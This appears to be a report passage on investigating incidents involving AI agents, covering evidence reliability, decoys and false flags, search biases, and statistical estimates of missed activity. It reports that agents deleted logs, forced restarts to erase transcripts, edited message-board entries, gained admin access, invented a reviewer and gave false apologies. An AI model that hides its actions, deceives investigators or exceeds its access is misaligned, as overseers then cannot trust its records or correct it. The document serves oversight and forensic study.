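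Many agents also wanted to remove earlier entries, because they thought the scorer would look for the first place the answer appeared. Some realized that the log files they could edit or delete in their own working environment were not the real record. A few deleted them anyway in case it helped. Others tried to force a restart of the environment, which would have erased some recent activity from the transcript. Wijk and colleagues saw no attempt to rewrite past entries succeed by July 13, the end of the period they investigated, but they could not rule out that one had.

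The message board offers a partial check on the transcripts, since each message should match a command in the transcript of the agent that sent it. Agents also tried to edit and delete messages on the board. Wijk and colleagues saw none of these attempts succeed and think it unlikely that such changes materially altered the board. But this finding is based on the transcripts, so the board needs to be checked against other evidence. It was part of the package store, where agents gained administrator access more than once, and OpenAI did not copy its contents until July 20.

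The transcripts and the board also both came from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues could ask for more data but could not retrieve it directly from the company's systems. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the team noticed no sign that this was wrong. The two records are at least partly independent for checking whether agents altered the evidence, but they count as one source for checking whether OpenAI left anything out. To check for omissions, an investigator would want to compare them with Hugging Face's own logs.

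Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. They did not catch it lying about what it read, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

### Concealment in METR's 44 incidents

As of June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions. METR scored each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). In 25 cases (57%), the agent showed at least some of both. In five (11%), it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from a transcript or other log, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

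The cases are not a random sample, so these percentages don't measure how often misbehaving agents conceal their actions. Eighteen came from METR's tests of what models can do. METR had found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, and after a quick review it kept the cases it considered most interesting. Cases that involve deception are probably more likely to seem interesting, which would raise the percentages.

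Another 24 cases came from public documents, which METR searched with an AI agent. Twenty-one were in Anthropic's system cards, the company's published reports on its models, and three were in an OpenAI blog post. Nearly half the collection thus comes from Anthropic's publications, which may be because its models misbehave more often than others or because it describes more of what it finds. METR also left out tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and many of the public accounts contained little information on which to base scores.

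Selection most affects the finding that no agent effectively erased evidence. If an agent had removed every trace of its actions, nobody would have known about the case, and METR could not have included it. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or did not report.

METR began the collection for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and the last two cases came anonymously from companies that took part in that report. The participants were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its private information, and could also redact or anonymize that information. A company could therefore have kept out a worse case that it knew of.

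## Allowing for decoys and false trails

An intruder who cannot delete or falsify a record may still influence how investigators interpret it, for example by leaving something more obvious for them to find.

### Decoys, cover stories and false flags

A decoy is activity that an intruder wants investigators to notice so that they overlook something else. A cover story misleads investigators about the intruder's motive. A false flag is evidence that an intruder plants to make investigators blame the wrong party.

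The burglar at the accounting office could have used all three. She could have smashed the storeroom window and emptied the shelves as a decoy, and the investigators might have spent their first day there. The missing cash box would be a cover story if she had come for the client's tax file and took the box to make the break-in look like ordinary theft. She could also have dropped a former employee's key card by the back door as a false flag.

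Analysts don't always distinguish between these terms. TechTarget reports that Craig Terron, a threat analyst, called fake ransomware a false flag, although such a program may mislead victims about the attacker's purpose without implicating anyone in particular.

Decoys harm scoping the most because they affect both where investigators look and when they stop. A cover story mainly affects what they look for. If they think the burglar wanted cash, they have little reason to ask who could have read the files in the partners' room. A false flag usually does the least harm, since investigators can list every computer an intruder used without knowing who the intruder was. But a false flag can still narrow the search if they look only for the tools the wrongly suspected group normally uses.

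### A false flag at the 2018 Winter Olympics

In February 2018, a program now called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. According to Talos, Cisco's security research group, the attack reportedly took the Olympic website offline, so people could not print their tickets, and the Wi-Fi failed for reporters at the opening ceremony.

Analysts soon found clues pointing to different groups. The program checked for a file called evtchk.txt, a name very similar to file names in earlier malware from Lazarus, a group that the US government links to North Korea. It also wiped large files in the same unusual way as a Lazarus program, and it shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a Chinese group. Talos pointed out that anyone could have copied these features. BAE Systems had already published the Lazarus file names and wiping method,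 and the APT3 tool was based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download.

Another clue seemed much harder to fake. Microsoft's programming tools add a short block of data, called a Rich header, to most programs built with them. The header lists the tools used and how many parts of the program came from each. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that the header in Olympic Destroyer's wiping component was identical to one in a Lazarus program, which suggested that the same people had built both.

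Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the program. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft tool from the 1990s, but the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist then. The program also began with a start-up routine that only the 2010 version of Visual Studio produces. When Kaspersky's analysts built an almost identical program with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header. They concluded that the attackers had copied the header from the Lazarus program.

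Kaspersky also found another copy of the wiper, apparently built less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang. This copy no longer waited 60 minutes before shutting a computer down, and its header looked genuine. Kaspersky thinks the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to add the fake header. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) reports that the North Korean attackers had always protected their malware's operations with passwords of more than 30 characters, whereas Olympic Destroyer used "123".

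These mismatches showed that the header was fake, but not who had copied it. *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, an entry in a legal reference work by the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, cites an October 2020 statement in which the UK government blamed Russia.

### Ransomware beside a data wiper

On February 23, 2022, a few hours before Russia's invasion, a program called HermeticWiper began destroying data in Ukraine. The Slovak security company ESET (2022) saw it on hundreds of systems in at least five organizations. In some of the attacks, the intruders also installed ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that its operator can demand payment for the key. On one machine, the wiper arrived at 5:49 p.m. UTC, the ransomware 17 minutes later, and a second copy of the wiper 19 minutes after that.

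This makes little sense as extortion, because victims have no reason to pay for files that the attacker is also destroying. The ransomware was also poorly made and much less sophisticated than the wiper. CrowdStrike's *Decryptable PartyTicket Ransomware Reportedly Targeting Ukrainian Entities* explains that a coding error made it generate the same key every time it ran, so CrowdStrike could publish a script that recovered the files. Names inside the program, such as "403forBiden", referred to American politics. CrowdStrike concluded that the ransomware's crudeness, political messages, timing and targets were consistent with an addition to the wiper attack rather than a real attempt at extortion.

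It is less certain that the ransomware was a decoy. Symantec's *Ukraine* (2022) and Kaspersky's *Elections GoRansom* call this likely, while ESET says only that the ransomware was "potentially" there to hide the wiper. None of them had direct evidence of what the attackers intended. Kaspersky also suggests that the attackers may have added the ransomware to make their other attacks more effective. ESET saw far fewer copies of the ransomware than of the wiper, so in many places it could not have distracted anyone. Since a wiped computer no longer starts, the ransomware could at most have delayed the discovery of the wiper or confused victims about its purpose. A clearer example of a cover story is WhisperGate, an earlier wiper used against Ukraine, which its makers disguised as ransomware.

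The wiper could distract investigators from the full scope of the incident as much as the ransomware could. Symantec found that attackers had entered one Ukrainian organization on December 23, 2021, stolen credentials, and installed a backdoor on January 16. Investigators who dated that incident from the day the computers failed would have missed two months of activity. The wiper also overwrote the Windows event logs, so they would have had fewer records to reconstruct that activity from.

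### Why a first find makes a second less likely

Even without a decoy, people who have found one thing are more likely to miss another. Radiologists noticed this in the 1960s and called it "satisfaction of search", because they thought people felt satisfied after finding one abnormality and stopped looking. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research since then and reports that such misses can account for up to a third of certain kinds of radiological error.

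Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, tested the effect by hiding semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests. They made three versions of each of 36 scenes, one with an easy face, one with a hard face and one with both. Each of the 60 participants, none of whom had radiological training, saw one version of every scene. Participants found the hard face 58.3% of the time when it was alone, but only 48.1% of the time when the scene also contained an easy face. The average drop was about half the standard deviation of the individual drops (a standardized effect of 0.49).

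The participants also stopped searching sooner after finding the easy face. When they missed a hard face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was alone, but 12.8 seconds if they had found the easy one. Those who kept looking longer after a first find tended to detect more of the hard faces.

Eighteen radiologists did a shorter version of the experiment. Their detection rate for hard faces fell from 68.5% to 50.0%, a standardized effect of 0.68. The sample was small, and they were looking for faces in forests rather than tumors in X-rays, but their training evidently did not prevent the drop.

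The measured size of the effect depends heavily on the method of calculation. Adamo and colleagues show that four published methods give standardized effects between 0.93 and 1.63 on the same data from an earlier experiment. Some methods exaggerate the effect because they count only trials in which people found the easy target first, which leaves out many trials in which the hard target was easier than usual to spot. Hollingworth and colleagues corrected for this bias and still found a drop, from an expected 55.4% to 46.2%.

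Stopping early is only part of the explanation. A first find may also lead people to look for similar things, or take up attention they need to find the next one. In one chest X-ray study that Adamo and colleagues discuss, radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. The investigators at the accounting office made a similar mistake with the 11:40 p.m. log-in.

People may also notice a second problem and decide not to report it. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, 20 radiologists read 64 chest images twice, once with and once without a simulated lung nodule. Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues used the same design with tired radiologists in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*. They note that in recent studies, adding a nodule changed how readily radiologists reported other abnormalities, whereas earlier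 studies using film had found a loss of accuracy. An investigator who has already explained an alarm may likewise leave a strange log entry out of the report because it no longer seems worth mentioning.

Simple reminders have not solved the problem. In *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*, radiologists who followed a spoken checklist were still much more reluctant to report anything else when a nodule was added. Berbaum and Caldwell, in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, found that computer prompts did not counteract the effect even when they always pointed to the right place. Removing the first target has worked better. Adamo and colleagues report that people missed fewer second targets if the first disappeared once they had found it. In another experiment, people who saw the same display again later,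 without the first target, did as well as if the remaining target had always been alone.

None of these experiments tested incident investigators, who may work in teams for weeks rather than alone for 30 seconds. Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010), in *Generalized "satisfaction of search"*, reproduced the effect with untrained people and non-medical images, and found that it depended on factors such as how common each kind of target was. But in most of this research the missed target is of the same general kind as the first, such as a second fracture. *How did I miss that?* argues that this makes the research a poor model for overlooking something of a different kind, as when a radiologist looking for pneumonia misses a cancer. Investigators who find malicious software and overlook a stolen password may be closer to the radiologist who misses the cancer. It is reasonable to expect a first find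 to make investigators less thorough, but the percentages from these experiments cannot be used to estimate by how much.

### Comparing explanations instead of confirming one

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, proposed a method for avoiding early commitment to one explanation, called "analysis of competing hypotheses". Analysts list several explanations at the start, then check how well each piece of evidence fits each one. They pay most attention to evidence that fits some explanations and not others, and they try to reject explanations rather than confirm a favorite.

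Suppose the investigators at the accounting office have learned that nobody on the staff worked late on Saturday. They have also noticed that the burglar left two newer laptops beside the one she took.

| Evidence | Ordinary theft | Theft as cover for copying files | Theft, with an employee working late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash box and laptop missing | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Log-in and long print job at night | Unlikely | Expected | Expected |
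| No employee worked late | Expected | Expected | Very unlikely |
| Two newer laptops left behind | Unlikely | Plausible | Unlikely |

The missing cash box is the most striking evidence, but it fits all three explanations equally well, so the investigators can't use it to choose among them. The staff's whereabouts almost rule out an employee working late, which leaves two explanations.

Investigators can use odds to work out how strongly the evidence favors one explanation over the other, which the table does not show. Suppose the theft is cover for something else in 1 in 10 burglaries like this one. Out of 1,000 such burglaries, 100 are cover and 900 are ordinary thefts. If burglars use the office computers and printer in half of the cover cases and 10% of the ordinary ones, that happens in 50 cover cases and 90 ordinary ones. If they then leave newer laptops behind in 40% of those cover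 cases and 10% of those ordinary ones, 20 cover cases and 9 ordinary ones match all the evidence. The chance that this theft was cover is therefore 20 out of 29, or about 69%.

The same calculation is shorter in odds form. The odds that the theft was cover start at 1 to 9. If it was cover, the print job is five times as likely and the abandoned laptops are four times as likely as they would be otherwise, so the investigators multiply the odds by five and then by four, which gives 20 to 9.

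They can multiply in this way only if the two pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. If the burglar left the newer laptops because the printing had made her late, the laptops add little to what the print job already showed. Without the laptops, the odds are only 5 to 9, or about 36%. The result also depends on the starting estimate. If only 1 in 100 such thefts were cover, the same evidence would raise the chance to about 17%. Investigators will rarely know these numbers precisely, but writing them down shows which ones the conclusion depends on.

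### Evidence that is cheap to plant

Suppose the investigators now find a price list for used laptops on the floor. It looks like something a thief would drop, and they might judge it ten times more likely to be there if the theft was ordinary than if it was cover. That would cut the chance that the theft was cover from 69% to about 18%.

But a burglar who wanted to look like a thief could print such a list in a minute. If 3% of ordinary thieves would drop one and 2% of burglars staging a theft would plant one, the list is only 1.5 times likelier under ordinary theft, and the chance that the theft was staged falls from 69% to about 60%. If both would leave one equally often, the chance stays at 69%. The strength of any such evidence depends on how often somebody faking the scene would produce it, and if it is easy to fake, they may produce it nearly as often as the real thing would.

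The file names in Olympic Destroyer were easy to fake. They made it less likely that the resemblance to Lazarus was a coincidence, but they did little to distinguish Lazarus from an imitator. The Rich header was more persuasive because it was more obscure, but it was also a block of data that somebody could copy. Making the whole program match the header would have taken far more work, which is why checking the header against the rest of the program was so informative.

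An intruder can also plant evidence of a decoy, leaving a few mysterious traces to make investigators search for a second operation that never happened. Investigators should therefore ask how easily someone could have faked the clues that made them suspicious.

### Three practical checks

Investigators can list every known action and mark the ones that the apparent objective did not require. Someone who only wanted cash had no need to print documents at the accounting office, and someone who only wanted a ransom had no need for a wiper in the Ukrainian organization that Symantec describes. But unexplained actions are common, because intruders explore, make mistakes and change their minds. OpenAI's agents took thousands of failed actions against Hugging Face, so a few that seemed pointless would not suggest a decoy. A decoy is more likely when a group of unexplained actions would make sense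 together under a different objective.

Investigators can also compare the effort behind an attack with its apparent reward. ESET found that the attackers in Ukraine had used a digital certificate issued in April 2021, ten months before the attack, and that in at least one organization they had probably taken control of a server that manages the whole network. That is a lot of preparation for ransomware whose encryption anyone could undo. Investigators can also look for an explanation when one part of an attack is much cruder than another, although the cruder part may have been added at the last minute, as Kaspersky suspected here.

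The most useful check is to give the records to a separate team and tell it to ignore the main finding, because people in the experiments did better once the first target was gone. The second team should get the original records, with entries that clearly belong to the known activity marked so that it can set them aside. It should not get the first team's timeline, which would pass on the first team's assumptions. At the accounting office, the second team would be told about the cash box, the laptop and the back door, and asked what else happened between Thursday and Sunday. Entries that might belong to either the known activity or a hidden one should stay unmarked, because both may have used the same accounts.

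This might have helped the Office of Personnel Management, whose staff watched one intruder while another established access, although nobody has shown that the first intruder was a decoy.

### Keeping the suspicion from becoming endless

One objection to allowing for decoys is that any finding could be one, including whatever investigators find behind the first. If they treat an empty search as proof that the intruder hid well, no result could reassure them, and the investigation would never end.

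Investigators should make their suspicion specific enough to test. Before searching, they should write down what the visible activity might be hiding, where the hidden activity would have left traces, and what result would make them less suspicious. They only need to look in places on the list of everything the intruder could reach. If they find nothing, they must lower their estimate of the chance that something is hidden, as the owners of the 100 burgled offices did.

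In the burglary example, 20 of the 29 matching cases were cover. If a further search would expose the hidden activity in 80% of them, it would find 16 and miss four. An office where the search found nothing would be one of the remaining 13 cases, four of which were cover, so the chance that the theft was cover would fall from 69% to about 31%. A second, independent search that was equally good would lower it to about 8%. In practice, a second search would usually help less, because the first would already have found the easier cases.

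Most investigations start with much less reason for suspicion. If nothing unusual has turned up and the chance of a decoy is still 1 in 10, one such search lowers it to about 2%. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm the hidden activity could do. An owner might accept a 2% chance that someone copied an old price list, but keep looking if it were the keys to every client's bank account.

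### Whether AI agents have used decoys

The published accounts of the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute do not describe any AI agent using a decoy against investigators. In the institute's worst case, the agent invented a reviewer and made an "honest mistake" apology. These were closer to a cover story than a decoy, and the agent used them on people around the software project before any investigation began. The known falsified commands in OpenAI's transcripts were small tests, not distractions.

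A decoy that worked might not appear in any of these accounts. But an agent planning one might well have mentioned it in its chain of thought, as the institute's agent did when it planned the timing of its false comments. Investigators found no such plan in the transcripts they read closely, which is some evidence that those agents did not use decoys. The evidence is weaker for the much larger number of transcripts that nobody read closely.

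An agent can also distract investigators without meaning to. A noisy attack may take up their attention while a quieter run goes unnoticed, and satisfaction of search could affect them just as it would with a planned distraction. Staff at the UK institute reviewed every run even though the alert had already led them to a serious case.

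## Estimating how much remains unfound

A second team can be useful even if it finds almost nothing new. If two teams search independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how much both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, and software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many errors remain in a document or program. The second team should therefore search from scratch, rather than look only for what the first team missed.

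### Capture-recapture

Suppose an intruder has spread through a company's network, and two teams look for compromised computers without sharing their findings. Team A finds 40, team B finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, so together they have found 46 different computers.

Team B found 24 of team A's 40 computers, or 60%. If team A's computers are typical, team B also found about 60% of all the compromised computers. Team B found 30 in total, so there would be about 50 compromised computers. The two teams together found 46, which would leave about four unfound.

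Biologists call this method capture-recapture because they catch some animals, mark and release them, and count the marked animals in a second catch. The formula is N = n₁ × n₂ / m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each search and m is the number found by both. Here it gives an estimated total of 40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

When the overlap is small, this formula tends to give too high a total, and when there is no overlap it gives no answer. Chapman's correction, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, reduces the problem. It barely changes the result for the two teams, giving 49.8. It makes more difference in an example from USENIX, a computing association, in which someone marks 41 frogs and later catches 62, six of them marked. The correction lowers the estimate from 424 frogs to 377.

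Chance also affects how many computers the two lists share. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 44 to 55 compromised computers. Since the teams have already found 46, up to nine more could remain unfound.

The estimate assumes that the set of compromised computers stays the same during both searches, that every computer is equally easy to find, and that the teams work independently. It also assumes that the teams recognize when they have found the same computer. If one team lists computers by name and the other by network address, and they fail to match six of the 24 computers that both found, the estimate rises from 50 to 67.

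The method also doesn't account for anything that both teams are certain to miss. Suppose the intruder controls ten more computers that neither team's tools can examine. The true total is now 60, but the two lists and their overlap don't change, so the estimate is still 50. The teams would think they had found 92% of the compromised computers when they had found 77%.

### Why the total is usually too low

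The estimate will be too low if some computers are harder to find than others, even when both teams could find any of them. Suppose 100 computers are compromised. Half are office PCs with good monitoring software, and each team finds 80% of them. The other half are old servers with poor logs, and each team finds 20% of those.

| | True number | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimate |
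|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office PCs | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 50 |
| Old servers | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 50 |
| All computers | 100 | 50 | 50 | 34 | 74 |

Neither team copied the other, but both lists consist mostly of PCs. Team B found 68% of the computers on team A's list, which suggests that it found 68% of all the computers, although it found only half. Estimating PCs and servers separately solves the problem in this example. But investigators often don't know in advance which computers are hard to search, and small groups give unreliable results. If the teams had shared three servers instead of two, the estimate for servers would have been 33 instead of 50.

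Teams also find the same things because they use the same software, start from the same known traces or read the same incomplete logs. This increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

The estimate will instead be too high if the teams divide up the work, because their findings will overlap little even if together they have found nearly everything. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an experiment with this problem, in which one search looked for citations by label and the other by name. An author who has cited something by label has no need to cite it by name too, so the name search found only 21.4% of the citations found by label. Some of the name matches were also false. Both problems make the estimated total too high. In an incident investigation, though, two teams are more likely to miss the same things than to divide the work this neatly,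 so the estimate will usually be too low.

### Learning from what has turned up only once

A single team can also use the number of things it has seen only once or twice to estimate how much it has missed. Suppose analysts read a random sample of 200 unauthorized actions by an AI agent and sort them by technique. They find 30 techniques, of which ten appear once and five appear twice.

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next action will involve a new technique by dividing the number of techniques seen exactly once by the number of actions. Here that is 10 / 200, or 5%. This works because if you set aside each of the 200 actions in turn, only ten would involve a technique that doesn't appear in the other 199.

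The analysts cannot tell from this how many techniques are missing, because the 5% could come from one fairly common technique or from dozens of rare ones. They can estimate the number with Chao1, a formula by the statistician Anne Chao. It adds f₁² / (2f₂) to the number of techniques already seen, where f₁ is the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. This gives 30 + 100 / 10 = 40 techniques, so about ten are missing. If no technique was seen exactly twice, the analysts add f₁(f₁ − 1) / 2 instead.

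Chao1 is easiest to understand when all techniques are equally common. If there are 100 techniques and each appears once on average, about 37 will be missed by chance, about 37 will appear once, and about 18 will appear twice. The formula estimates the number of unseen techniques as 37² / 36, or about 38, which is very close to the actual 37. If some techniques are much rarer than others, many of the rarest won't appear at all, and the formula's estimate will be too low. Statisticians therefore treat Chao1 as a lower bound.

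Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied both formulas to fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it millions of varied inputs to see whether any make it crash. A tester whose fuzzer has run for a week without a crash has the same problem as an investigator whose search has found nothing. Böhme treated each path an input can take through the program as a species, and counted how many species the fuzzer had seen once or twice. These are the results for a program that reads images:

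| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The fuzzer had found no crashes, so any crash would have counted as a new path. The chance that the next input finds a new path is therefore an upper limit on the chance that it causes a crash.

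The estimated total from the 12-hour figures was about 6,370 paths. But after a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 and the estimated total was 5,408, so the supposed lower bound had been about 18% too high. The formulas assume that the chance of taking each path stays constant, but this fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new code and varies them. Böhme found large errors early in the tests of six programs, with the average estimate after one minute ranging from about a tenth of the eventual total to about seven times that total. The average error fell to within 10% after 12 hours for four of the programs and after 48 hours for the other two.

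Even these errors are uncertain, because Böhme did not know the true totals and used the estimates at 100 hours instead. For one program, the average number of paths found rose from about 7,700 at 100 hours to 10,800 at 800 hours. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* that researchers have lacked large programs whose true totals are known, and propose generating artificial ones.

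Investigators who follow one trace to the next have the same problem as the fuzzer, since each find changes where they look. They should instead apply these formulas to a random sample whose size they decide in advance. If they recalculate after every item and stop when the result looks good, they will tend to stop when the estimate is too low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper limit on the chance of an unseen kind of failure, which is meant to hold whenever the tester stops. It compares this limit with Good-Turing on 4,961 sessions from the SWE-Chat dataset, for which the true chance can be calculated.

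### Planting items to see whether the search finds them

Investigators can measure recall directly by planting known items among the records. Suppose someone adds 20 fake traces to a copy of the logs without telling the searchers, who then find 15 of them and 30 real traces. Their recall on the fake traces is 75%. If their recall on real traces is the same, there are 40 real traces and the searchers have missed ten.

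With only 20 fake traces, the 95% range for recall is roughly 50% to 90%, so there could be from 33 to 60 real traces. The four known incidents that Anthropic's large scan detected are an even smaller test, since a scan with 47% recall would detect all four about one time in 20.

A bigger difficulty is making the fake traces realistic. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) credits Mills with proposing in 1972 that errors be planted in software. Later researchers objected that planted errors are much easier to find than real ones. If the searchers in the example are only half as good at finding real traces as fake ones, their 30 finds are 37.5% of the real traces, and the total is 80 rather than 40.

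To make the test harder, investigators can ask people who know how intruders hide to create the fake traces. Investigators also need a reliable list of the planted traces, so that nobody later mistakes one for real evidence.

### Sampling what the search discarded

Lawyers have a similar problem when they must hand over every relevant document in a court case. Software ranks the documents, and the lawyers read only the ones most likely to be relevant. They can then estimate how many relevant documents they missed by reading a random sample of the rest.

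Suppose investigators search 100,000 log entries this way. They read 2,000 entries that the software selected and find that 300 came from the intruder. They then read a random 1,000 of the 98,000 discarded entries and find two more. At that rate, the discarded pile would contain about 196 of the intruder's entries. The search would then have found 300 out of 496, a recall of about 60%.

This calculation is very imprecise because it depends on just two finds. The 95% range is roughly 24 to 700 missed entries, so recall could be anywhere from 30% to 93%. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives roughly 385 as the number of relevant documents needed in a random sample to estimate recall. The standard formula requires that number for a margin of error of five percentage points either way. If one entry in 200 is relevant, investigators would have to read about 77,000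 entries to find that many.

Because this is so much work, reviewers often use shortcuts, such as stopping after 50 or 200 irrelevant documents in a row. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) reports that stopping this way often leads to low recall and frequently misses the common target of 95%. If 1% of the remaining documents are relevant and reviewers read them in random order, there is a 61% chance that the next 50 will all be irrelevant and a 13% chance that the next 200 will be.

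Another shortcut is the countdown method, in which reviewers estimate the number of relevant documents from an initial random sample and stop when they have found that many. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) calls it seriously flawed because it ignores the uncertainty in the sample. If the estimate is 500 but there are really 600 relevant documents, the reviewers will stop 100 short and think their recall is 100%. If there are only 400, they will read the entire collection without reaching 500.

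### When a random sample contains nothing

By the statistical rule of three, if investigators read n random items and none is relevant, they can be 95% confident that the share of relevant items is below about 3/n. For example, if a random 3,000 of the 98,000 discarded entries contain no trace of the intruder, the share that do is probably below one in 1,000. If it were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of drawing 3,000 clean entries would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%.

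A rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 98 missed entries. The rule also assumes the readers recognize every relevant entry they see. If they recognize only half, the limit doubles to 196.

The rule is most useful for showing that something is not common, but provides little reassurance about rare events. Only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed in July involved break-ins to real systems. If Anthropic had instead read a random 3,000 runs, it would have had an 88% chance of missing all six. It could then have said correctly that fewer than one run in 1,000 was affected, without knowing about any of the break-ins.

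### How accurate the estimates have been

Researchers can test these methods properly only when they know the true total. Briand and colleagues used data from experiments at a NASA center, in which software professionals looked for errors in eight documents. Each document contained between 15 and 29 known errors, and six to eight people read it separately. The researchers formed every group of two, three or more readers, estimated the number of errors from the overlap in what each group's members found, and compared the estimates with the true number.

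With two readers, three of the main formulas gave typical estimates that were 36% to 52% too low, or 14 to 19 errors for a document that has 29. With three readers, they were 28% to 34% too low. Chao's formulas came closer on average but occasionally gave estimates that were far too high, in one case 15 times the true number. Briand and colleagues concluded that no formula was accurate enough with fewer than four readers. For four or more, they recommend a formula that accounts for some errors being harder to find than others.

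Briand and colleagues tried adding a fixed percentage to correct for estimates that are usually too low. They used the typical error on seven documents to correct the estimates for the eighth. The average improved, but the estimates became much more scattered. For individual documents, the corrected figure was often still too low or had become too high.

They also cite a study in which people simply judged what share of the errors they had found, and the median error in their estimates was zero. Those people had experience with similar documents, whereas investigators rarely learn the true extent of past incidents, so investigators' judgments may be less accurate. But the study suggests a formula is not necessarily better than an experienced person's guess.

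In a more recent test, described in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed recorded AI agent sessions on a test system and repeatedly shut down the programs that forward log entries, so that some entries were lost. A separate program counted every action. Each run in the main test had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them were missing from all the records that Theodoro used for the estimate.

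Those records were two activity logs and what Theodoro calls the end state, meaning the changes still present at the end of the run and any data the agent had sent out. The true number of actions was inside the estimate's 95% range in 269 of 277 runs (97%), and the estimate was typically off by about four actions. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs, mostly because of timing problems on the laptop that ran the test. Counting all 23 as failures lowers the success rate to 90%.

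This result depended on the end state. With the two logs alone, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. The same shutdown removed entries from both logs, so their overlap was of little use for estimating what both had lost. The end state also missed many actions, but it missed them because the agent later overwrote or undid the changes. It showed about 60% of the actions that both logs had lost and about 60% of the others, so it was nearly independent of the logs.

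Theodoro's earlier experiments show how easily the method can fail. In one, actions that were invisible in the end state were also a fifth more likely to disappear from the logs. The range then contained the true number only 19% of the time, though it was hardly wider than before. In another, the agent could run many operations with one command, which the logs recorded as a single entry. The success rate was 76% with one AI model and 20% with another. An investigator could not have detected these failures from the results. Theodoro therefore recommends checking how the logs work before relying on the estimate.

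### Little use in scoping intrusions

Investigators rarely seem to use capture-recapture to estimate the scope of a single intrusion. Published security studies mostly use it to estimate the number of incidents or infected machines across many victims. For example, *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) compares police reports, the records of incident response companies and the websites where attackers publish stolen data. It estimates that large companies in the Netherlands suffered 138 ransomware attacks from 2019 to 2022.

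One likely reason is that responders want to share every finding at once to contain the intruder, so their searches are not independent. Many intrusions also involve too few computers for a useful estimate. In the accounting office, where three computers showed traces of the intruder, two teams could learn very little from the overlap.

Investigations of AI agents are better suited to these methods because they can involve thousands of runs, and separate teams or programs can search the same saved transcripts. Investigators may also have two different records of the same activity, as when Wijk and colleagues tried to trace messages on the agents' message board back to transcripts.

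### What an adversary changes

An intruder may know what investigators look for and hide its most important actions accordingly. It might use ordinary malware on 50 office PCs and reserve a stolen password for the payroll server. Two teams could then estimate the number of infected PCs accurately and learn nothing about the server. Planted traces have a similar weakness, because they measure how well investigators find traces hidden in ways that someone on their own side thought of.

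Random sampling is more reliable because an intruder cannot control which records the investigators draw. The intruder can still prevent an action from being recorded or make the record look innocent, and no sample size corrects for that.

An intruder can also raise both Chao1 and the Good-Turing estimate by planting fake traces that each appear only once. In one of Theodoro's experiments, forging 5% of the entries in all three records made the range miss the true number every time. Investigators therefore need to confirm that each find is real before they count it.

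If they have done that and matched their records correctly, they should treat the estimated total as a lower bound. An estimate that four compromised computers remain is a good reason to keep looking, while an estimate of zero is only weak evidence that the search is complete. If both teams had found the same 46 computers, the formula would have given a total of 46, even if there were ten more devices that neither team could examine.

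## Measuring how much of the agents' activity the transcripts hold

Investigators need to know how much of the agents' activity their records contain, as well as how thoroughly they searched those records. They can measure this by drawing events at random from a second record of the same activity and checking how many appear in the first.

Wijk and colleagues measured how much of the agents' activity the transcripts held at OpenAI by tracing messages on the agents' message board back to them. A message with no matching command in the transcripts suggests that some activity is missing from them.

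### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators started their first visit, at the end of July, with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the board. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries.

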